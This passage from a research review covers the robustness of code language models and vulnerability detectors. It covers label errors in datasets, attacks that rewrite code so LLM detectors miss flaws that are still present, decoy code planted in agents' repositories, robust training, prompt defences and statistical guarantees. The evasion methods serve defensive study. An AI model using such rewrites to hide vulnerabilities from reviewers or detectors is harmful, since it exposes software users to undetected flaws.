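| DiverseVul | 55.7% | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| PrimeVul | 92.2% | 1.5% | 6.3% |

Two experts blindly reviewed 581 of these decisions and supported at least 90% in every group. The corrections sharply lowered detection scores. LineVul, a detector based on CodeBERT, had an F1 of 85.5 on BigVul with the original labels. The same model scored 59.4 with the corrected labels and test set, and 66.5 after retraining.

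Wrong labels distort robustness tests too. Suppose a detector flags a safe function that is labeled "vulnerable", and a rewrite changes the detector's answer to "safe". The test counts this as a successful attack, although the new answer is right. Training on rewritten copies makes the problem worse because every copy repeats the wrong label.

Even a correct label may be impossible to predict from the function alone. All 151 real vulnerabilities that Risse and colleagues found depended on something outside the function. For instance, one function divides by a parameter and crashes if the parameter is zero, but whether it can be zero depends on the code that calls the function. Yet a simple classifier that used only word counts scored about as well as the best published detectors. Renaming and adding dead code change these counts, so a detector that relies on similar evidence will be easy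 to evade.

Duplicates inflate scores further by letting a detector recognise functions from its training data. *OpenAnt* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which 17% to 99% of samples in common datasets were duplicates. Newer benchmarks try to fix these problems. BenchVul, from *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025), has the same number of examples for each of 25 common weaknesses, and a check found 92% of them correct.

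### Language models under rewriting

Large language models can look for flaws without training on these datasets, but rewriting affects them too. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* tested six models on 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions. The attacker could make five kinds of edit, all designed to leave the flaw in place. A function counts as resistant only if the model flags it before the attack and after every edit.

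| Model | Attack made for | Flagged before the attack | Resistant, among flagged functions | Resistant, among all functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | This model | 31.0% | 0.13% | 0.04% |
| CodeAstra | This model | 69.1% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| StarCoder2-15B | This model | 99.0% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Another model | 22.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | Another model | 46.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
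| GPT-5-mini | Another model | 73.6% | 56.0% | 41.2% |

CodeAstra initially flagged 3,454 functions but kept flagging only four of them through all five edits. GPT-5-mini did far better, at 41.2%, but that figure is only an upper bound because the attack was made for a different model. Against an attack made for another model, CodeAstra kept flagging 5.0% of its functions, about 40 times as many as against the attack made for CodeAstra itself.

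Other studies also found that scoring well on unmodified code doesn't guarantee robustness. *SoK* (2025) reached this conclusion after attacking six language models and a fine-tuned UniXcoder, which did better than the language models on unmodified code. In *Digital Camouflage* (2025), GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 reliably found flaws in unmodified C code but did much worse after a compiler tool disguised it.

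A model's measured robustness can vary widely between tests. UniXcoder lost the most accuracy of the six detectors that Risse and Böhme tested on Devign, but it lost only 0.1% on average in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*. The two studies used different rewrites and data, so one benchmark is not enough to show that an architecture is robust.

Training a model to explain its answer may make its performance steadier when code is rewritten. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned with explicit reasoning mostly lost no more than 1.12 points of F1 when the code changed. But a steady F1 is weak evidence of robustness, because a model can achieve it by flagging about the same number of functions regardless of what they contain. F1 can also hide a shift in behaviour. In *LLMxCPG* (2025), rewriting programs from PrimeVul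 lowered a detector's precision and raised its recall, which means it flagged more code.

### Is robustness worth measuring near chance?

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave 68 language models pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. They compared the models with an imaginary detector that flags every function with the same probability $p$, without looking at it. This detector gets a pair right, or exactly the wrong way round, equally often:

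$$\Pr(\text{right}) = \Pr(\text{reversed}) = p(1-p), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+2p}$$

A detector that flags code at random with probability $p$ flags everything when $p = 1$. On pairs of vulnerable and safe code, it then has an F1 of 66.7 without labeling both members of any pair correctly. A better measure is the share of pairs labeled correctly minus the share with both labels reversed, which has an expected value of zero for this detector at every $p$. For 37 of the 68 models, the result was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

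Some of the strongest models did only slightly better. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 (67.2) of the seven models the researchers accessed through an API. It flagged both versions in 81.9% of pairs, got 11.1% right and reversed 1.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 had a lower F1, 62.8, but got 17.7% right and also reversed 1.9%.

A robustness score means almost nothing for a detector that scores near zero on this measure. A detector that flags everything has an attack success rate of 0% and a robust accuracy of 50% on balanced data, which is higher than many trained detectors would score under attack. Testing a detector that scores near zero can still reveal which surface features it relies on, but not how well it protects anyone.

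A more useful test would count a pair only if the detector flags the vulnerable version and marks the patched one as safe under every rewrite tried. This score cannot exceed the share of pairs that the detector gets right without an attack, which was 6% to 25% for the seven models on six benchmarks. For now, improving detection would therefore raise the score more than improving resistance to rewriting could.

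Some evidence suggests that detectors can improve. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple linear classifier on the internal activations of open models, using pairs of vulnerable and patched code of similar length. It ranked the vulnerable version above its patch in 78% of pairs, compared with 64% for a classifier based on word frequencies. The models' written verdicts ranked only 50% to 57% of pairs correctly, so the activations contain information that the verdicts don't use. But the signal follows the code that patches add, so the classifier may only be recognising added checks, which an attacker could imitate.

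False alarms also need to be measured on code with a realistic share of vulnerable functions. In the corrected collection that Zhang and Chen released, that share is about 3%. If SySeVR trained with ZigZag kept its published error rates on 10,000 functions with the same share, it would find about 240 of the 300 flaws and raise about 815 false alarms. A reviewer would have to check more than four functions for each flaw found.

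Running the code avoids part of the problem, because an input that triggers a flaw should still trigger it after a behaviour-preserving rewrite. The checks by Zhang and Chen took about 20 minutes of agent time per function and cost about $60,000 in total, or $1.67 each. But they started from a known fix, which isn't available when examining new code for flaws. Rewriting can also make it harder for an agent to find an input that triggers the flaw, and failing to find one doesn't prove that the function is safe.

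## Do large code language models need robust training?

Researchers developed most robust-training methods for code on models far smaller than the language models programmers use today. A large model's training data includes many ways of writing the same program, so the model might already handle rewritten code well. Robust training would then require more computation, and perhaps reduce accuracy on unmodified code, for little gain.

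### Early tests of larger models

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, tested whether language models can follow an unusual renaming. They put a line like this before a Python function:

```python
len, print = print, len
```

After this line, `print` returns the length of a list and `len` displays text, so the body of the function must swap the two names as well. For 1,000 functions from GitHub, the researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the swapped body and to the original body, which was now wrong. All the models, including the GPT-3, OPT and CodeGen families, gave the wrong body the higher probability. In the GPT-3 and OPT families, larger models favoured it more strongly. When asked to choose between the two versions, Anthropic's chat models chose correctly in 10% to 18% of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4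 in less than 4%.

This test is harsher than renaming a local variable because it gives a familiar name a new meaning. Programmers seldom do that, although some popular libraries redefine built-in functions.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, measured robustness on more ordinary changes. They applied over 30 kinds of change to function descriptions, function names, syntax and layout. For the syntax tests, they gave a model the first half of a correct solution, rewrote that half and asked the model to finish the function. A model passed a problem only if its programs worked for all five random versions of every kind of syntax change. These are the results for the Python version of CodeGen on two collections of short problems, HumanEval and MBPP:

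| Model size (parameters) | HumanEval, original | HumanEval, every rewrite | MBPP, original | MBPP, every rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 40.2% | 11.0% | 45.0% | 2.7% |
| 6 billion | 51.8% | 15.2% | 53.5% | 2.7% |
| 16 billion | 54.9% | 15.9% | 57.1% | 3.8% |

Larger models generally solved more problems in every version, but they were also less consistent. Averaged over all the tests, the share of problems on which some change turned a right answer wrong, or a wrong one right, rose from 27.9% for the smallest model to 35.9% for the largest.

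The scores under rewriting are low partly because the measure is strict. Six kinds of syntax change with five versions each can produce 30 programs per problem. A model that got each program right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 30 right on only 4% of problems.

### Models and agents in 2025 and 2026

Some recent models still lose a lot of accuracy when code is rewritten. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) used CruxEval, a benchmark in which models predict what short Python functions return. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 99.24% on the original functions and about 76.4% after the researchers renamed variables or rewrote the code in other ways. The other frontier model they tested was more robust. Renaming lowered accuracy by only about four points on average.

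GPT-5.2's near-perfect score may partly reflect memorised answers, since CruxEval is public. Le and colleagues suspected the same of the models they tested, including GPT-4o. If they were right, renaming revealed that the original scores were too high, which is a different problem from models being confused by new names. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) also warns that predicting a program's output is an imperfect measure of understanding it.

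Performance can drop much more on program repair. In *HEJ-Robust* (2026), renaming local variables reduced the share of bugs that models fixed within ten attempts by between 50.5% and 57.3%, and larger models often lost more than smaller ones. But the five models were fine-tuned versions of older ones such as CodeT5 and PLBART, so the result is a poor guide to current systems.

The best evidence on coding agents comes from *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, August 2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B on 54 real software issues from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the programs that let a model read files and run commands. An agent succeeded if its fix passed the project's tests.

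For each issue, the researchers made 20 random variants of the whole repository. Each variant used three of 14 transformations, such as renaming local variables, swapping the branches of an `if` statement or adding dead code. The sampler chose files at random but always included those the agent would have to fix. Two transformations added unused strings or methods containing keywords from the issue, so that these decoys would turn up in the agent's searches. To check that the transformations preserved behaviour, the researchers ran about 43,000 tests from three projects, and no result changed.

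Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, even when the code stays the same. Mahmud and colleagues therefore ran each agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each variant. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Scaffold | Verified, original | Verified, points lost | Pro, original | Pro, points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 89.1% | 1.3 | 76.4% | 1.9 |
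| OpenCode | 81.2% | 1.9 | 79.3% | 3.7 |

Success fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the drop was statistically significant in six. Chance alone would produce fewer than one significant drop on average. But the confidence intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because the method assumes that an agent that solved an issue 20 times out of 20 would never fail on it. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro, and three issues accounted for about two-thirds of it.

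A model's robustness also depended on its scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent and 5.5 in OpenCode. Rewriting also made even successful runs on SWE-bench Verified 4.0% to 22.9% more expensive, depending on the model and scaffold.

Some agents noticed the rewriting. One that used MiniMax found the changes in the latest commit and restored the earlier version of the code. An attacker who wrote the code from the start would leave no clean version to restore.

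Robust training has little to gain on ordinary differences in coding style, where models lose only two or three points. These figures are much weaker evidence about attacks, because Mahmud and colleagues chose the variants at random and a search could find worse ones. Language models that look for vulnerabilities did far worse when an attacker chose the edits. Claude Opus 5, which is newer than any of the four models, also lost much more than two or three points on vulnerability analysis under some transformations, even though nobody searched for its worst case.

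### What changes when the model writes code

A classifier is robust if its answer stays the same after a rewrite. A model that writes code often has to change its answer. If someone renames the loop variable `i` to `b` in an unfinished function, the model must use `b` in the rest of it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CodeFort*, therefore define robustness by whether the finished program works:

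$$\mathrm{Cor}\big(T(x) + f(T(x))\big) \quad \text{for every } T \in \pi$$

Here $x$ is the unfinished program, $T$ is a rewrite from the allowed set $\pi$, and $f(T(x))$ is the model's continuation of the rewritten program. $\mathrm{Cor}$ means that the rewritten program and its continuation together pass the tests.

Training doesn't optimise this condition directly. It usually minimises a loss that runs over the whole sequence of tokens:

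$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

This creates a problem for data augmentation. If a training program contains an added dead statement, the loss rewards the model for predicting that statement, so the model learns to write dead code.

The loss is also an imperfect measure of whether a program passes its tests. One wrong token can break a program while barely changing the loss, and a correct program that differs from the training example can have a high loss. Measures of similarity to a reference program have the same weakness. In *HEJ-Robust*, models produced repairs that no longer worked, but CodeBLEU, a common similarity score, did not detectably drop.

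Min-max training on test results would take an enormous amount of computation. To find out whether a rewrite makes the model fail, the adversary has to generate a whole program, one token at a time, and run it. With 20 candidate rewrites and five attempts at each, a single training example would require 100 generated programs, and the search would have to start again as the model changed. Agents need far more computation per attempt. Mahmud and colleagues ran agents 17,280 times on 54 issues, without any search or training.

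An adversary could instead search for rewrites that raise the token loss, which doesn't require generating programs. But the rewrites it finds might make the reference solution less likely without making the model's own solution fail. Most studies that train code-writing models have used random changes rather than searching.

### CodeFort's random rewrites

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of CodeGen on public code, with up to two random changes in each rewritten program. Their full method adds rewritten copies of about a quarter of the programs in each batch and changes the training in three ways:

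- It leaves unnatural additions, such as typos and dead code, out of the loss, so the model learns to read them but not to write them.
- It trains the model to make similar predictions before and after the rewrite at every token that the rewrite left alone.
- It hides some variable and function names from the model's attention, so that the model relies on them less.

The next table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning and with simple data augmentation, which replaces a quarter of the programs with rewritten versions. For the robust scores, a model must write a correct program for each of ten random versions of a change.

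| Model | Training | Clean | Robust, all changes | Robust, syntax changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B | None | 44.3% | 13.7% | 2.2% |
| CodeGen-6B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.3% | 20.2% | 2.6% |
| CodeGen-6B | Data augmentation | 45.3% | 28.1% | 27.7% |
| CodeGen-6B | CodeFort | 45.5% | 29.6% | 27.7% |
| CodeGen-350M | None | 21.9% | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| CodeGen-350M | Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.7% | 7.5% | 1.5% |
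| CodeGen-350M | Data augmentation | 24.1% | 10.6% | 8.6% |
| CodeGen-350M | CodeFort | 24.7% | 12.5% | 10.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning barely improved robustness to syntax changes, while training on rewritten code, with either simple augmentation or the full CodeFort method, raised the larger model's score on them about tenfold. Simple augmentation provided 7.9 of the 9.4 points that CodeFort added to the larger model's overall robust score. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, CodeFort lowered the larger model's clean performance by 1.7 points but raised the smaller model's by one point.

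Using contrastive learning to train the smallest model to give similar vectors to two versions of a program raised the model's robust score only from 7.5% to 7.8%. A related method had worked better on models that summarise code.

Zhang and colleagues used ReCode's transformations for both training and testing, so the gains may not carry over to other transformations. They also didn't search for the worst-case transformation at either stage.

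### Training on noisy instructions

In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (February 2026) tested robustness to changes in the English instructions rather than in the code. The changes included typos, random capitals, synonyms, different tenses, and translation into another language and back. They fine-tuned models with one to seven billion parameters on either the original or the altered instructions. The scores below are HumanEval averages over six models, counting two numerical precisions of CodeLlama-7B separately.

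| Training | Original instructions | Altered instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 6.2% |
| Fine-tuning on original instructions | 30.9% | 26.3% |
| Fine-tuning on altered instructions | 29.9% | 26.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself. Altering the instructions raised the score on altered tests by half a point and lowered it on the original tests by one point.

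Liu and colleagues emphasise the relative drop in score from original to altered instructions, which shrank from 12.8% to 8.2%. This measure makes the benefit look larger, because a lower score on the original instructions also reduces the drop. DeepSeek-Coder, the best of the models, scored lower on both kinds of test after training on altered instructions. CodeLlama-7B gained up to four points on altered tests, but its scores after ordinary fine-tuning already differed by six points between the two precisions.

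Liu and colleagues recommend altering 50% to 70% of the training examples. They didn't test renamed variables or restructured programs, so their results don't show whether this would help with those changes.

### Learning to write equivalent programs

*SemRep*, from March 2026, trains a model to rewrite code. In the first stage, the model receives a program and must produce a different one that does the same thing. Reinforcement learning rewards it if the new program compiles and gives the same outputs on a set of tests. The researchers reject exact copies, since returning the input unchanged would earn the full reward. In the second stage, the model learns to carry out editing instructions. The finished model first writes an equivalent version of the program and then makes the requested edit.

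This training uses test results directly, so it avoids the mismatch between token loss and working code. It also doesn't require the model to imitate one particular rewrite.

The researchers applied SemRep to QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and compared the result with QwQ-32B after ordinary fine-tuning with an equal training budget. They changed the descriptions, syntax and layout in EditBench, a collection of real editing tasks, and measured consistency, the share of tasks with the same test results before and after these changes.

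| Model | Solved, original | Solved, changed | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 50.9% | 47.2% | 76.9% |
| QwQ-32B, ordinary fine-tuning | 53.7% | 50.9% | 75.0% |
| QwQ-32B, SemRep | 57.4% | 53.7% | 88.9% |
| GPT o4-mini | 57.4% | 53.7% | 83.3% |

SemRep made the results much more consistent but didn't reduce the loss in performance when the code was changed. The percentages fit a set of 108 tasks, on which SemRep solved four fewer after the changes and the ordinary fine-tuned model three fewer. SemRep therefore scores higher on changed code because it is better at editing in general.

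The abstract reports a 6.7% gain in robustness, which matches SemRep's relative advantage in consistency over GPT o4-mini. SemRep's advantage over the fine-tuned baseline is 13.9 points. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the extra rewriting step, which might remove some of the changes before the model starts editing.

Tests can miss differences between two programs. If the tests run only part of the code, the model can earn the full reward for a rewrite that breaks the rest. The researchers suggest symbolic execution, which analyses many possible inputs at once, as a stronger check.

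### Defences that leave the weights alone

Programmers who use a closed model can't retrain it from scratch, but they can change the prompt. *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* tested this approach in 2023. The researchers took Python functions that Srikant and colleagues' attack had altered in up to five places to fool a small seq2seq model. They asked larger models to choose each function's name from a list of 500.

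One defence added examples of attacked functions with their correct names to the prompt. Another told the model to remove print statements and code that could never run before choosing a name. The researchers also gave GPT-4 examples of the attack and a list of the kinds of changes, and asked it to write a better instruction. The table covers the functions that each model had named correctly before any attack or defence.

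| Defence | GPT-3.5, wrong under attack | GPT-4, wrong under attack | GPT-4, no longer right on original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 21.0% | – |
| Examples of attacked code | 30.2% | 14.6% | 8.1% |
| Handwritten instruction | 24.7% | 16.6% | 8.2% |
| Instruction written by GPT-4 | 6.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

GPT-4 did no worse on attacked functions than on the originals when given the instruction it had written. Another instruction, which GPT-4 wrote from examples without the list of changes, worked nearly as well, with 4.3% of answers wrong under attack.

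However, the researchers altered the functions to attack a different model, before they wrote the defences. An attacker who knew the prompt could use dead code that looks useful, or a kind of change the prompt doesn't mention. Reminders to avoid vulnerabilities also did little against the misleading names in *NameTrap*.

The researchers also let the models answer "I don't know". GPT-3.5 gave that answer for 83% of the attacked functions but also for 28% of the originals, while GPT-4 never did. Asking a model for a numerical confidence score didn't help either. For some functions, its answer varied from run to run even though its stated confidence stayed high.

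Two other approaches avoid retraining. One is ENBECOME's vote over copies with edited names. The other, from *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026), adjusts a trained model's attention to help it with obfuscated code. Adjusting attention requires access to the model's internal computations, which companies that sell closed models don't normally give customers.

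### Guarantees for random rewrites

It is much easier to guarantee that a large model rarely fails on random rewrites than to prove that it never fails on any allowed one. Suppose a tester draws rewrites of a program $x$ from a distribution $D(x)$. The failure rate is

$$q = \Pr_{x' \sim D(x)}\,[\,f(x') \ne y\,]$$

If the model answers correctly on $N$ independent draws, the tester can say with 95% confidence that

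$$q \le 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$$

A model with a failure rate above the bound would have less than a 5% chance of getting all $N$ answers right. Twenty correct answers give a bound of 13.9%, 300 give about 1%, and 3,000 give about 0.1%. For code generation, an answer counts as correct if it passes the tests, instead of if $f(x') = y$. The method treats the model as a black box, so it works for closed models and for any rewrite a tool can apply.

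Such a guarantee offers little protection against an attacker. If only one of 5,000 possible variable names fools the model, the tester could still correctly certify a failure rate below 0.1% for random names. The guarantee also applies only to the chosen distribution, so a sampler that added more dead code could give a different result.

Randomized smoothing also uses randomly changed copies of the input, but a valid certificate covers every change within its radius. The certificate's confidence level accounts only for error in estimating the vote over those copies.

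With agents, testers also have to allow for results that differ between runs on the same code. Suppose they can afford $R$ runs and use $K$ of them on each variant. Mahmud and colleagues show that the variance of the estimated success rate is

$$\frac{K\sigma^2 + \nu}{R}$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the true success rate differs between variants and $\nu$ is the average variance between runs on the same variant. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.04, $\nu$ is 0.10 and $R$ is 20, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with one run per variant and 12 with five. One run per variant therefore gives the best estimate of the average. But it can't show which variants are unusually hard, because any single failure may be bad luck. Looking for the worst case requires repeated runs on the same variant.

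Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, derive a statistical guarantee from the way a network responds to noise. In their simplest case, random noise changes each of $n$ input numbers by at most $c$. With probability at least $1 - \phi$, the network's score for each of $m$ inputs then moves by less than

$$\epsilon = C + c\gamma\sqrt{2n \ln\left(\frac{2m}{\phi}\right)}$$

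Here $C$ bounds the average shift that the noise causes, and $\gamma$ limits how quickly the score can change with the input. If the sign of the score determines the label, an answer is safe at this confidence level when its score is at least $\epsilon$ away from zero.

Zhou and colleagues point out that a large average shift weakens the guarantee even if the network is otherwise stable. They reduce the shift by subtracting a constant from the score, which needs very little computation. They tested models of seven to eight billion parameters on English classification tasks with typos and formatting changes. The simple formula assumes that the noise changes each input number independently, but renaming a variable changes all its occurrences together. They also give a more general version without this assumption, but they didn't test either version on code.

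### What is unknown about closed models

Companies that sell closed models don't publish their full training data or methods, so outsiders can't tell whether these models have already had robust training. If a model stays accurate after identifiers are renamed, it may have trained on rewritten programs, or it may be better at following code. If its accuracy falls, it may rely too much on names, or it may have seen the original benchmark during training.

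To measure what robust training adds, researchers need two copies of the same model that differ only in that training. *CodeFort* makes such comparisons with open models of up to six billion parameters, and *SemRep* with open models of up to 32 billion. Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on the largest closed models.

Closed models are also harder to attack thoroughly. Without the weights, a tester can't compute gradients and has to query the model repeatedly or reuse attacks made for another model. Miceli-Barone and colleagues couldn't get the probabilities their main experiment needed from the chat models they tested, so they used a multiple-choice test instead. After OpenAI withdrew public access to its Codex models, nobody could repeat the researchers' experiments on them without the company's help.
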